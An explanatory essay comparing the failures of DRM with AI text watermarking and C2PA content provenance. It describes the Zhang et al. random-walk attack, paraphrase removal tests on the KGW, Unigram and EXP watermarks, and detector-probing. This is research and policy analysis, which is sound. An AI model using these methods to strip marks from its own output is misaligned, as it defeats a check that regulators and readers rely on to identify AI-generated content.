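# Digital rights management as a warning for AI watermarking and content provenance

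## How DRM worked and failed, and how AI content is marked

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that lets a device play or open a file but restricts how the device's owner can copy or alter it. Film and music companies adopted it in the 1990s, and outsiders broke much of it. AI companies, camera makers and publishers now mark media to show where it came from. Critics expect those marks to fail the same way, or to work only if manufacturers take control of devices from their owners.

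AI providers mark content mainly with watermarks and provenance records. A watermark is an imperceptible pattern in the content itself that software with the right key can detect. A provenance record is a signed note, usually stored inside the file, about where the content came from and how it was changed. Since August 2, 2026, EU law has required AI providers serving the EU market to mark AI-generated content, so the comparison with DRM is now relevant to systems in daily use.

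### A lock that ships with its key

Ordinary encryption protects a message from an attacker who doesn't have the recipient's key, but in DRM the recipient is also the suspected attacker. When a studio sells an encrypted film on disc, the buyer's player must contain the key because it has to decrypt the film to show it. The buyer, whom the studio suspects of wanting to copy the film, can take the player apart, so the film is protected only by the difficulty of finding the key inside the player.

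In a 2016 talk, Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner against DRM, gave the example of a DVD bought abroad that will not play at home. The player can decode the disc, but the player's manufacturer has set it not to, and the owner is not allowed to change the setting.

Even when the key is well hidden, a film must play as light on a screen and sound in the air, and a second machine can record both. This gap is called the analog hole. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, noted that a video-capture card costing about $100 was enough to record and share subscription television.

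### Three broken systems

The film studios' scheme for DVDs, the Content Scramble System (CSS), dates from 1996. According to the US Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), manufacturers of DVD players paid an administrative fee for a set of secret "player keys" and promised to keep them confidential. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to reverse-engineer a licensed player for Windows and extract its keys. He seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on the Linux operating system, which had no licensed player at the time. His program, DeCSS, turned a DVD into an ordinary file of virtually identical quality. By the end of the year hundreds of websites were posting it.

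The studios also had a legal defense. Congress had passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998 to implement an international copyright treaty. Its section 1201 is the best-known anti-circumvention law, a law that forbids breaking a technical protection or supplying the tools to break it. The ban on breaking protections covers measures that control access to a work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* gives the example of decrypting a Blu-ray disc to watch it on an unauthorized device. The ban does not cover breaking measures that only prevent copying, though whatever the person does afterwards may infringe copyright. The ban on tools applies to anyone who traffics in technology designed primarily for circumvention.

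Eight studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, under the ban on tools because he had put DeCSS on the magazine's website. In August 2000 they won an injunction barring him from posting the program or knowingly linking to it, and the Second Circuit upheld it in November 2001. By then the code had long since spread, and Biddle and colleagues described it circulating through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts. The law has lasted much better than CSS did. Every three years the government considers temporary exemptions for people whom the ban keeps from lawful uses, and the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the tenth such round in June.

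The record industry's attempt at DRM is the closest precedent for AI marking because it relied on watermarks. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, wanted to hide an inaudible mark in recordings. Compliant players would check for the mark and reject songs that had been compressed, as songs copied over the internet usually had been. In September 2000, SDMI invited the public to break four candidate watermarks and two other technologies in about three weeks. For each watermark, it supplied one song both with and without the mark, and a second song only with the mark. Contestants had to make the mark in the second song undetectable without audibly changing the song, and could check on a website whether they had succeeded.

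*Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, reports that a team mostly from Princeton and Rice universities defeated all four watermarks. The team had no documentation and no copy of the detector, so it had less to work with than a real pirate would have had. It remained in dispute whether the altered music would have satisfied trained "golden ear" listeners, but the team was confident that it could reduce the distortion with more marked music to study. The team turned down a share of the prize money because taking it meant giving up the right to discuss the findings.

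Publishing the results turned out to be the harder part. On April 9, 2001, SDMI's lawyer warned the team in a letter that disclosure "could subject you and your research team to actions" under the DMCA, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*. The researchers withdrew their paper from a conference that month, then asked a court to declare that they had a right to publish. The industry promised not to sue, the researchers presented the paper in August, and a federal judge dismissed the case in November. Edward Felten, who led the team, would have preferred an enforceable ruling, according to *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), a press release from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that represented the researchers. Instead, the government and the record companies assured the researchers that the law did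 not cover such research.

Sony BMG, the world's second largest record company, put copy-protection software on customers' computers. It could not encrypt the music because its CDs had to play in ordinary CD players. Instead, each protected disc carried a program that Windows ran automatically when a customer inserted the disc, and the program blocked other software from reading the music. Halderman and Felten's *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* examines the two systems Sony BMG used: XCP, on more than 4.7 million discs, and MediaMax, on over 20 million. Customers could keep the protection from loading by holding down the Shift key while inserting a disc.

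The discs were weak copy protection, and their software did real harm. XCP hid itself with a rootkit, the kind of program intruders use to conceal their presence, and left the computer more open to other attacks. MediaMax installed itself before the customer responded to the license agreement and stayed even if the customer declined. After the security researcher Mark Russinovich described the rootkit on October 31, 2005, Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs and issued uninstallers, which opened new security holes. Class actions followed. In January 2007 the company settled with the US consumer regulator, the FTC, whose chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, said, "Consumers' computers belong to them." Sony BMG agreed to exchange the discs for unprotected ones and to pay customers up to $150 for damage caused by trying to remove the software.

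Halderman and Felten attributed these problems partly to how DRM works, not just to carelessness. Users can best protect themselves against malicious software by knowing and controlling what runs on their machines, and many DRM systems depend on weakening that knowledge and control. The same concern applies when provenance schemes rely on cameras and phones to authenticate what they record.

### One copy is enough, but enough for what?

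Biddle and his Microsoft colleagues had explained in 2002 why better engineering would not rescue such systems. They assumed that some fraction of users will get hold of any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if copying is possible and interesting, and that fast connections link those people. They called the resulting sharing network the "darknet". One skilled person can then remove the lock for everyone else, because the others can download the unlocked file. They called a system weak if a break in one player could be applied to every other player of its class ("break once, break everywhere"), and CSS was their model case. But a single unprotected copy also defeats a stronger system once the network is fast enough.

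They had further objections to using watermarks to police players. Every player's detector would need a secret key, typically the same one, and someone would extract it. A player with a detector is also worth less to its buyer than one without, so only legislation would get detectors into homes. They were less critical of marks that identify the purchaser of a particular copy, because the publisher keeps the key and no customer's device needs it. AI text watermarks share that feature.

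Whether DRM failed depends on its goal. It plainly failed to keep songs and films off file-sharing networks. Halderman and Felten suspected that decision makers in the record business knew this, and inferred from the design of the discs that the labels had other aims, such as slowing the copying of CDs between friends and charging extra for moving songs to an iPod. Judged by sales, the DVD did better than the industry had hoped, and Biddle and colleagues counted its encryption, CSS, among the commercially successful DRM technologies, although Johansen had broken it three years earlier.

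DRM also survives in streaming. Netflix and similar services encrypt their films and let only approved apps and devices decrypt them. Pirate sites offer copies of the same films, but the encryption still stops an ordinary subscriber from saving a film and keeping it after canceling. It also gives the service some control over which devices can play the film. It is harder to say how much encryption has contributed to streaming's success. Biddle and colleagues expected sellers to beat free copies on convenience and low cost, and a cheap subscription fits that forecast whether or not the films are encrypted.

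### How a text watermark works

A language model generates text roughly one word at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next word is, and when several are plausible, a random number determines which one is used. A text watermark replaces that random number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. The watermark adds nothing to the text that a reader could find, such as hidden characters or odd vocabulary.

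Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would fit about equally well as the next word. In a simplified version of the scheme, suppose the key and the preceding words together give "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, and the model picks the word with the 1. In another sentence, the same key may give "grey" the 1, so neither word appears suspiciously often.

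Anyone who holds the key can repeat the calculation for the words on the page and count the 1s. Across twenty such choices, a writer without the key would land on the 1 about ten times, while the watermarked model lands on it all twenty times. A writer without the key would do that by chance about once in a million, so that would be the false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts wrongly reported as marked, for a detector that required twenty out of twenty. In practice, the detector has only the finished text and cannot determine for certain which words were free choices, so it checks whether the passage as a whole leans statistically toward 1s, which takes much more text than this example suggests.

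Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Google tried the method on live traffic to its Gemini models and found no significant difference in users' ratings. The watermark can only be added where the model has a choice of words, and after "2 + 2 =" it has none. Computer code and dense factual prose therefore carry less of the watermark, and a human text that Claude has only proofread may carry too little to detect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that several older models may not mark text reliably when a customer changes the word-sampling settings.

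Anthropic expects some of the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewording. A 2023 mathematical proof shows that, under stated assumptions, an attacker can erase any watermark without clearly damaging the content. A positive result means only that Claude was probably involved at some point, as author or heavy editor. A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text, since another company's model would use a different key.

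The provider keeps the watermark key. No customer owns a device that contains it, so nobody can do to Claude what Johansen did to DVD players. That removes one of the darknet paper's objections to watermarks, though perhaps not the most troublesome one. The researchers who beat SDMI's watermarks didn't have the key either, but they could use a website to check whether the mark was gone. Anthropic plans to offer a detection service, which might give attackers a similar way to check.

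### How a Content Credential works

A provenance record accompanies content and describes it without changing it. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a project involving more than 300 organizations and individuals. The standard calls its record a Content Credential or manifest. Some cameras and photo editors attach one, and Claude attaches one to the image files it produces.

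A credential has three parts (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about how the file was created or edited, such as which earlier images went into it or perhaps which prompt produced it. The claim ties those statements to the signer, and the signature seals the whole record. Every credential must contain at least two assertions: a list of the actions the signer says someone performed on the file, such as "created" or "edited", and a "hard binding", which ties the record only to this file.

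The binding usually uses a hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from the file's data. Changing a single pixel yields a different number. The camera or program writes the hash into the record and signs the record with its signing key, a secret number that produces signatures others can check without knowing the key. Software that receives the file computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signature.

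If a forger retouches the picture, the hashes no longer match. If the forger corrects the hash in the record, the signature no longer fits. If the forger then signs the record again with their own key, the checking software finds that the signer's certificate does not trace back to an issuer on C2PA's trust list. A successful forger therefore needs a trusted key or a device that will sign a false scene, and how tightly manufacturers must lock devices to prevent this is disputed. Passing the check shows only that the record is intact and comes from a trusted signer. C2PA does not judge whether the statements in the record are true.

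Anyone can delete the record without changing how the picture looks, because it is extra data in the file. A screenshot never includes it. C2PA acknowledges that platforms routinely remove or corrupt these records, for example when a social network resizes a photo for display. The file then has no record, like most files, and nothing in it shows whether it ever had one. The standard allows the signer to keep a copy of the record in an online repository and put a watermark in the image that points to it, but the record can then be recovered only if the watermark survives.

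The three technologies differ most in where the secret sits and in who has a motive to attack.

| | What it protects | From whom | Who holds the secret | Who wants the lock or mark gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRM | The seller's control over copying and playback | The paying customer | The seller, and every licensed player in customers' homes | Customers who want to copy the file or play it elsewhere |
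| AI watermark | The means of telling that an AI system was involved | People who pass AI output off as human work | The AI provider | Those same people; many other users have no reason to care |
| Signed provenance | The link between a file and the record of its origin | Forgers who alter the file or the record | The signer: a camera, program or publisher | People hiding an AI origin or an edit; a news photographer wants to keep it |

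## The case that AI watermarks can be removed

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had represented the researchers who broke SDMI's watermarks, later published an essay called *AI Watermarking Won't Curb Disinformation*. At the time, AI companies did not yet watermark text. The essay never mentions DRM, but its argument resembles earlier ones about DRM.

People crop, rotate and resize pictures all the time, so a useful watermark has to survive those edits, and engineers can design for them. An attacker who knows about the watermark can alter the file's data directly to remove it, and the picture may look the same afterwards. Surviving everyday editing is therefore weak evidence that a watermark will survive a deliberate attack.

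EFF considered text harder to protect, because a text watermark depends on word choice, which rewording changes. Another AI can do the rewording, perhaps one less capable than the model that wrote the text, as long as no law requires the second AI to add its own watermark.

If anyone can use the watermark detector, an attacker can keep editing the content until the detector no longer finds the mark. If only the AI company can use it, everyone else has to send the company whatever they want checked, including private messages, and a social network would have to send every post to the big AI companies. EFF's last argument is that a state that runs disinformation campaigns can build its own model and has no reason to watermark the output, which would be a problem even if nobody could remove a watermark.

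DVD encryption and Sony BMG's copy-protected CDs also hindered ordinary customers and failed to stop people who set out to defeat them. EFF saw no strong reason to expect AI watermarks to succeed and some good reasons to expect them to fail, but it did not prove that they would.

### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions about the attacker. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with limited computing power can erase without clearly damaging the content's quality. The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which only have to withstand a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. At a minimum, a weak watermark must survive copying and pasting.

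The attacker starts with a prompt and the watermarked answer to it. They can query the watermarked model but do not have its key, and may not know which watermarking method it uses. They also lack an unmarked model of similar quality, because with one they could generate a new answer instead of removing the watermark. The attack succeeds if it produces a text that the detector does not flag and that answers the prompt at least as well as the original.

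The new text has to answer the prompt as well as the original did, but its meaning can differ. A student who asked for an essay, for example, can hand in a different essay that would get the same grade. Earlier attacks tried to preserve the meaning. Zhang and colleagues defend the looser standard by arguing that whatever matters to the attacker belongs in the prompt. If the prompt leaves a character's name open, the choice of name can carry part of the watermark, and the attacker can change the name. A prompt that fixes the name rules out both.

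The attack depends on two assumptions. The attacker can score the quality of any answer to the prompt from 0 to 1, and can make small random changes that have some minimum chance, possibly well below certainty, of leaving the answer no worse. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the result is at least as good as the original answer, discards it otherwise, and repeats. This process is a random walk over the set of good answers.

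The walk also has to satisfy a mixing condition. The good answers can be drawn as a map, with a path between two answers wherever one small change can turn the first into the second. It must be possible to get from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one (the map is "irreducible"), and the walk must not be locked into a fixed cycle (it is "aperiodic"). After enough steps, the chance of ending at a particular answer then barely depends on where the walk started. The number of steps this takes is the mixing time.

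Write f for the watermark's false positive rate and T for the longest mixing time across the models and prompts in question. The theorem states that the attacker succeeds with a probability of about

(1 − f) / 2

after a number of attempted changes that is at most proportional to T / p.

The division by two arises because Zhang and colleagues cautiously require the mixing condition only for answers of at least median quality, so the guarantee covers about half of the watermarked answers an attacker might start from. An extended version of the theorem replaces the median with any percentile v, and the attacker's probability of success then approaches (1 − v/100)(1 − f) as the walk gets longer. With a false positive rate f of 1%, the basic version gives the attacker a 49.5% chance. If the mixing condition holds for all but the worst 5% of answers, the chance rises to about 94%.

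### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has 10,000 equally good answers, and the secret key marks 100 of them. The watermarked model always gives one of those 100, so the detector flags every answer it produces. A person who writes one of the 10,000 without the key has a 1% chance of writing a marked one, so the false positive rate is 1%.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each accepted change in the attacker's walk has a one in ten chance of scrambling the answer completely, so that it could be any of the 10,000, and suppose the watermark stays fully detectable until that happens. After 10 accepted changes, about 35% of answers have never been scrambled. The detector flags all of those and 1% of the rest, about 36% in total. It flags 13% after 20 changes and 1.5% after 50. Further changes bring the figure closer to 1% but never below it, because a fully scrambled answer has the same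 1% chance of carrying the mark by accident as a person's own work.

This result holds even if the key is secret. The attacker's changes and quality judgments do not depend on the key, so neither does the text that a fully mixed walk ends on. The detector therefore flags that text at its false positive rate, which is by definition its chance of flagging a text chosen without regard to the key. The SDMI contestants could check on a website whether they had succeeded. This attacker needs no detector, but has to estimate the mixing time to decide when to stop.

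A designer could make the attack less effective by accepting more false positives, but the detector would become too unreliable to use. If it flagged half of all unmarked texts, an attacker would have at most an even chance of evading it, but half of all honest students would be wrongly accused. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, a university that checks 1,000 human-written essays should expect to accuse about ten innocent people.

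### Are the assumptions realistic?

Zhang and colleagues support the quality assumption with the rule of thumb that checking work is easier than producing it. The attacker could even ask the watermarked model to grade the answers. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) point out in *Watermarking in the Sand* that a grade can be a single number or a yes or no, which is too short to carry a watermark.

They defend the random walk by arguing that watermarking also requires many good answers to choose from. With a false positive rate of 1%, the key can mark only about one good answer in a hundred, so there must be many good answers. When only one answer is right, as with a set of equations, the attacker can't move to another good answer, but the model can't embed a watermark either. This argument shows that there are many good answers, but not that small changes connect them or that the walk mixes in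 a reasonable time. The main technical reply to the paper focuses on that gap.

Zhang and colleagues expect progress in AI to help the attacker. Better models can judge text, pictures and sound more accurately and suggest better changes to them, but greater skill does not make a watermark easier to plant. In their thought experiment, a prompt has a million good answers, and the attacker adds an arbitrary condition that only about one in a million texts would meet. A model capable enough to meet it would have roughly one answer to give, which leaves no choices for placing a watermark. The models of 2023 could not meet such a condition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their wider claim, that checking is easier than producing, is a conjecture.

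### Tests on working watermarks

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three published text watermarks, KGW, Unigram and EXP. They applied each one to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and had it continue news articles from their opening words. They then used a much weaker language model to generate replacements for short stretches of text, and a scoring model and GPT-3.5 to check whether each new version was good enough.

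The detection scores below are measured in standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, so unmarked text scores around 0. A detector with a 5% false positive rate flags anything above 1.645. GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, judged quality by comparing the texts before and after it. It gave −1 when it strongly preferred the original, +1 when it strongly preferred the altered text and 0 otherwise.

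| Watermark | Detection score before | Detection score after | Average quality verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

The average loss of quality was small, though it was measured only on texts where the attack had succeeded. The team also checked that the weaker model could not have written text as good on its own. When it wrote 40 continuations by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text every time. The attack also worked on longer texts. Beyond 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), the watermark score of untouched text kept rising with length, while the score after the attack leveled off.

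These results are weaker than the theorem guarantees. A fully mixed walk would lower the average score to about 0, but for KGW and Unigram it stayed near 1.5. The team chose a walk long enough to bring the average below the 5% threshold, and expected longer walks to lower it further. An average just under the threshold implies that a fair number of individual texts still scored above it.

They ran a smaller test on two image watermarks, Stable Signature and Invisible Watermark, in which another image model repainted small patches of each picture. Before the attack, the chance that an unmarked image would produce as strong a detection result as a watermarked one was, on average, a few in 100,000 or less. After the attack, that chance averaged about 6% for Stable Signature and 21% for Invisible Watermark, again with a slight loss of image quality. They called these results preliminary because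 the repainting model was not much weaker than the models under attack. They described the attack in general as inefficient, but with the advantage that it requires no knowledge of the particular watermark.

### How well the attack holds up

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions directly, using three text watermarks (KGW again, plus SIR and Adaptive) on the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Nobody can compute the mixing time for a map of all possible essays, so they checked whether the walk's starting point could still be identified. They took two answers to the same prompt, altered one in up to 1,000 steps, and asked AI models which answer the altered text had come from. If the walk had mixed, the models could only have guessed. Across 4,555 tests, the first model identified the origin almost 99% of the time, and two stronger models resolved every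 remaining case.

They also doubt that small edits can turn any good answer into any other without making it worse along the way. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits would produce muddled blends of the two, which a strict judge would reject. Good answers may therefore fall into separate groups. Bigger edits could move between groups, but each one is more likely to damage the text.

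The automated judges were unreliable too. The team compared their verdicts on 795 altered texts with human verdicts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained for the task, was wrong about roughly one edit in five, and such errors accumulate over a long walk. The full attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average. Human reviewers checked some of these successes and thought most of the texts had become worse, which lowered the estimated success rate to about 10%.

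That 10% understates the danger because it averages 21 combinations of watermark and editing method, and an attacker would pick a good combination. Sentence-by-sentence rewriting removed the SIR watermark 75% of the time, or 49% after allowing for quality. The Adaptive watermark was much more resistant, with 18% at worst. The ten reviewers were volunteers who saw at most 20 texts for each combination. The attack sometimes worked even though every text was still traceable to its source. Since a text can lose its watermark while keeping its plot, slow mixing undermines the theorem's guarantee more than it protects the watermark.

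Computing time was a real obstacle in these tests. One method that rewrote the whole document took 213 seconds per step, or nearly six hours for 100 steps. But the tests used models from 2025 or earlier as judges and editors, and Harel-Canada and colleagues warned that cheaper reasoning models might become accurate enough to sustain the attack. Models have improved a lot since then, which supports Zhang and colleagues' forecast, at least about judging quality.

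*Disappearing Ink* (2025) extends the random-walk argument to computer code, for watermarks that compute each choice from the few preceding words or symbols. The attacker uses rules that rewrite a program into an equivalent one, so the need to judge whether the result is still good may largely disappear. Under an assumption about how the rewritten programs are distributed, the detector again flags them at close to its false positive rate.

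### What the theorem leaves open

If either of Zhang and colleagues' assumptions fails, an attacker is no longer guaranteed to succeed, but a plain paraphrase may still remove the watermark. Weak watermarks remain possible even if both assumptions hold. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to keep AI output out of training data, trace exact copies, and make cheating less convenient for people who won't put in much effort.

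Work on weak watermarks has continued, and some of it includes proofs. In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) describe an image watermark for an attacker who may change the image only by a limited amount, measured in the random numbers from which the image model starts. They prove that no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than one who blindly adds random noise about 1.4 times as large as the limit. This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because a random walk over good pictures has no such limit and can change the scene itself.

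Lee and Chang also give stronger support to EFF's worry about public detectors. An earlier defense used a secret transformation to hide the boundary between "marked" and "unmarked" images. Lee and Chang showed that an attacker who can submit a large batch of images to the detector can reconstruct the transformation and reuse it against every later image, much as one extracted player key opened many DVDs. Their own scheme withstands such batches, but the proof assumes that the attacker sends all the queries before receiving the image whose watermark is to be removed. It therefore does not cover the attacker EFF described, who edits one image and keeps checking it.

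The theorem does not apply to digital signatures. A random walk defeats a watermark by reaching another good text or picture that the detector does not flag, but it will not produce the matching signature that a forger needs for the altered file. Zhang and colleagues mention cryptography as a way to establish where data came from, and EFF considered signed camera images more workable than AI watermarks. However, taking a screenshot is enough to remove a Content Credential.

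### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic has never presented Claude's watermark as strong. The mark is sparse in code and factual prose, and it is hard to detect in short samples because they contain few word choices. When Anthropic explained the method in August 2026, it conceded that a complete rewrite removes the mark, but said it was then debatable whether the text was still AI-generated. That point is fair if a person rewrites the draft by hand, but weak if they have another AI do it, which is the case EFF had in mind.

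A translation by Claude carries the watermark, because Claude chooses every word of it. Anthropic warns on its help page that the mark may be lost when someone else translates Claude's text or mixes it into other writing. Anthropic has so far taken a middle course on EFF's question of who should have the detector. By November 2026 it was offering detection privately to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organizations, and to companies that must check their own output, with plans to widen access. Limiting access makes it harder for attackers to test their edits, but it also prevents ordinary readers from checking a suspicious text.

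The Next Web's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* reports that developers released removal tools within days of the August announcement, and that the most popular one comes with no guarantee that the watermark is gone.

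## The case that provenance needs control over people's devices

Every camera or phone that signs photos contains a trusted signing key, and a forger may own such a device. Critics argue that manufacturers can protect the keys only by locking devices against their owners, as they did with DVD players.

### A key hidden from its owner

*C2PA is just a stalking horse for DRM* (2023), a post on the blog Low Entropy, makes the argument most plainly. Its author writes technical specifications for a living and was responding to new C2PA cameras from Leica and Sony. A signature on a photo is useful only if nobody can use the key to sign a fake. A camera needs a key to sign photos, and an editing program needs one to sign a record of its changes. The photographer owns both the camera and the computer, and could extract the key or alter the software that uses it. The manufacturer therefore has to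 hide the key from the owner and make sure that only unmodified software can use it. The author concludes that technology which keeps people from information on their own computers is DRM.

The author worries much less about cameras than about editing software, because few people modify their cameras and those who do would lose only the ability to sign photos. Low Entropy's longer post on C2PA mentions possible abuses, though, such as a camera that stops signing after a repair or when the owner attaches another company's lens.

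Editing matters more because people edit nearly every photo before publishing it, if only to resize it. Any edit invalidates the camera's signature, and no software can reliably confirm that the edited picture is a fair version of the original, so viewers have to rely on the editing program's signed list of changes. A photographer who can alter the program could brighten a street scene, add a tank, and make the program sign a list that mentions only the brightening. To prevent this, the vendor must lock the program on the user's computer or run it on its own servers. The author concludes that open-source editors, whose code anyone may change, could not produce trustworthy records.

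The argument is sound for signatures meant to prove how a machine behaved. It doesn't apply when a newspaper signs its own pictures, because the newspaper has no reason to hide the key from itself. Jeffrey Yasskin suggested to the blog's author that writers, editors or publishers could sign instead, perhaps using an identity they already have, such as a website's domain name. Readers would then have to judge the signer's reputation, but nobody would have to lock a device.

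Even a locked camera restricts its owner less than DRM does. The DVD player in Cory Doctorow's example would not play a foreign disc, but a camera that can no longer sign its pictures still takes them. The owner's loss depends on what other people think of unsigned pictures.

### When people expect a signature

Gillmor and Stanley (2024), technology specialists at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), expect that loss to be serious. In *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation*, they imagine a world in which signed media are standard and people distrust everything else. A newspaper editor receives a picture signed by an image-editing program that "a creative kid wrote at home". The editor can't tell whether the kid keeps the signing key safe and signs only authentic pictures, so it is easier to trust Adobe, Microsoft or Apple. They call the likely result a "technically-enforced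 oligopoly", which would arise without anyone banning the kid's program.

They also worry about the risks to people who record the authorities. Someone who films police brutality may want to hear the police's account before revealing the video. If the only trusted editing software runs on a company's servers, the police may be able to get the video from the company before giving their account. Others may also dismiss recordings as untrusted when they come from people who cannot afford the latest phone.

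Signing is optional, and that is a good reply as long as unsigned media remain normal. But Low Entropy points out that in that case a forger can leave out the provenance record and nobody will notice. If everyone expected signatures, they would be more useful for exposing fakes, but honest people without them would be worse off.

More limited uses partly avoid this problem. If a news organization signed everything it published, readers could learn to expect signatures on its pictures without distrusting unsigned pictures from other sources. Low Entropy suggests this might be reason enough for a newsroom to adopt the technology, although it could mean replacing the cameras of every staff photographer and contractor. A signature could also help settle a dispute about a particular photo. Neither use would do much about anonymous fakes on social media.

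### Google's Pixel 10

Google's Pixel 10 phones show how much a manufacturer has to check before it can trust a phone in a customer's hands. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes the process. To get a trusted certificate for its signing key, the phone sends Google an attestation, a statement signed by its hardware that identifies the device and the software it is running. Google checks that the phone is genuine, that it started up in a certified version of Android, and that the request comes from a registered app. It also checks how recent the phone's security updates are. The phone must have created the key inside its security chip, which strongly resists attempts to extract it. To date offline photos, the phone uses a clock that runs separately from the one the user can set.

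These checks support the first half of Low Entropy's argument. The owner can't read the key, and someone who replaced Android with an uncertified version would presumably get no new certificates. The Pixel's camera app has C2PA's highest security rating, and Google is helping C2PA define further levels that rely even more on hardware, so the conditions for signing may become stricter.

The design leaves more room for open-source software than Low Entropy predicted. In principle, an open-source project could register its official app, which could then sign edits on a certified phone. But Google recognizes an app partly by its developer's certificate. Users who changed the code and built their own version would have to use a different certificate, so Google would treat their app as unregistered. They could still run it, but it would not produce trusted signatures.

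Google is also one of the powerful companies that Gillmor and Stanley had in mind. It makes the phone and its operating system, issues the certificates and sits on C2PA's steering committee. It wants to divide media into two groups, based on whether each item has verifiable proof of how it was made. Lynch and Hanna have a good reason for this, because people wrongly assume that every unlabeled image is real when only AI images carry labels. But the division would put a genuine video from an old phone in the same group as an unmarked fake.

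### Apple Reference Image

In September, Apple (2026) announced Reference Image, a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro. The photographer has to turn the mode on, whereas Google's camera app signs every JPEG photo. The sensor signs the pixel data on capture, before the usual processing, and the phone stores them as a "digital negative". According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the phone sends the negative to Apple's servers if the photographer wants a viewable reference image. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the phone's components belong together and that approved software handled the image, and produce a JPEG that Apple signs.

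This design doesn't require viewers to trust editing software. Apple (2026) objects that a failure anywhere in a C2PA editing chain can compromise the record without the viewer noticing. Apple's Photos app instead shows the reference image beside the ordinary photo, so people can see what has changed. The photographer can edit the ordinary photo with any program, including an open-source one, and nobody has to lock the program. Low Entropy had proposed something similar, in which the camera would sign the original and the edited version would point to it. A person still has to compare the two pictures and decide whether the changes matter.

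Apple has thus avoided Low Entropy's main concern, but it keeps a lot of control over the rest of the process. Outside experts can examine the software that develops the negatives, but only Apple can issue its signature. The check that components belong together could also complicate repairs, since a phone with a replacement camera from another iPhone would presumably fail it unless Apple had registered the new part.

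Apple can also withdraw its approval later. Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it can revoke individual photos or all photos from one sensor. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) had already found a similar warning in test software that Apple can refuse to authenticate photos from a possibly compromised sensor and cancel that sensor's past authentications. This is a sensible precaution, since a forger with a stolen sensor key could make any number of fake negatives. But Apple could also revoke an honest photographer's proof after publication. According to TechSpot, Apple doesn't need to see a photo to revoke it, which makes it harder to use revocation to censor particular scenes.

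For now, the mode works only with the main camera of phones that start at $1,199. Apple did not launch it in China, citing regulatory requirements, and at launch people in the EU could develop and view reference images but not capture them. Gillmor and Stanley's concern about people without the right device therefore applies to most of the world's photographers, although lacking the mode will do them little harm unless viewers start to expect reference images.

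### Proof without a name

A signature can also reveal who took a photo. If a phone signed every photo with the same key, anyone could link a photo its owner posted anonymously to one posted under the owner's real name. Google therefore uses each key and certificate for only one photo. Its certificate service also doesn't require a user account, because the attestation shows that the phone is genuine without identifying its owner. Google promises not to log information, such as internet addresses, that could connect a certificate to a person, and photographers' anonymity from Google depends partly on that promise.

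One-time keys also don't remove every identifying clue. Alec Muffett, a security specialist, notes that technical details can be highly distinctive in combination, and that a camera may leave identifiable traces in the picture itself.

Apple's reference images carry Apple's signature and no public credential for the photographer. Schneier's *Apple's Verified Photography System* (2026) says the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but the Apple passage he quotes says the aim is to prevent the public from linking photos taken by the same sensor. Apple itself can presumably link them, since it can revoke all of a sensor's photos at once. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers objected to how much the promised anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

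The photographer can also reveal too much by accident. 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came* describes privacy notices in the test software. Someone who chooses to include all of a photo's data when sharing it may also send unique hardware identifiers and the parts of the picture they cropped out. A source who shares a photo this way could put a bystander at risk, even after cropping out the bystander's face.

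The people who most need anonymity may also have the most use for proof that their footage is real. About fifteen years ago, people were dismissing real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake, and the human-rights group WITNESS began building its own tools for trustworthy photos and video. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that he and his colleagues at WITNESS wanted a mode similar to Apple's on every camera and had spoken to Apple about it around 2016. He welcomed Apple's decision but noted that it leaves some questions unanswered.

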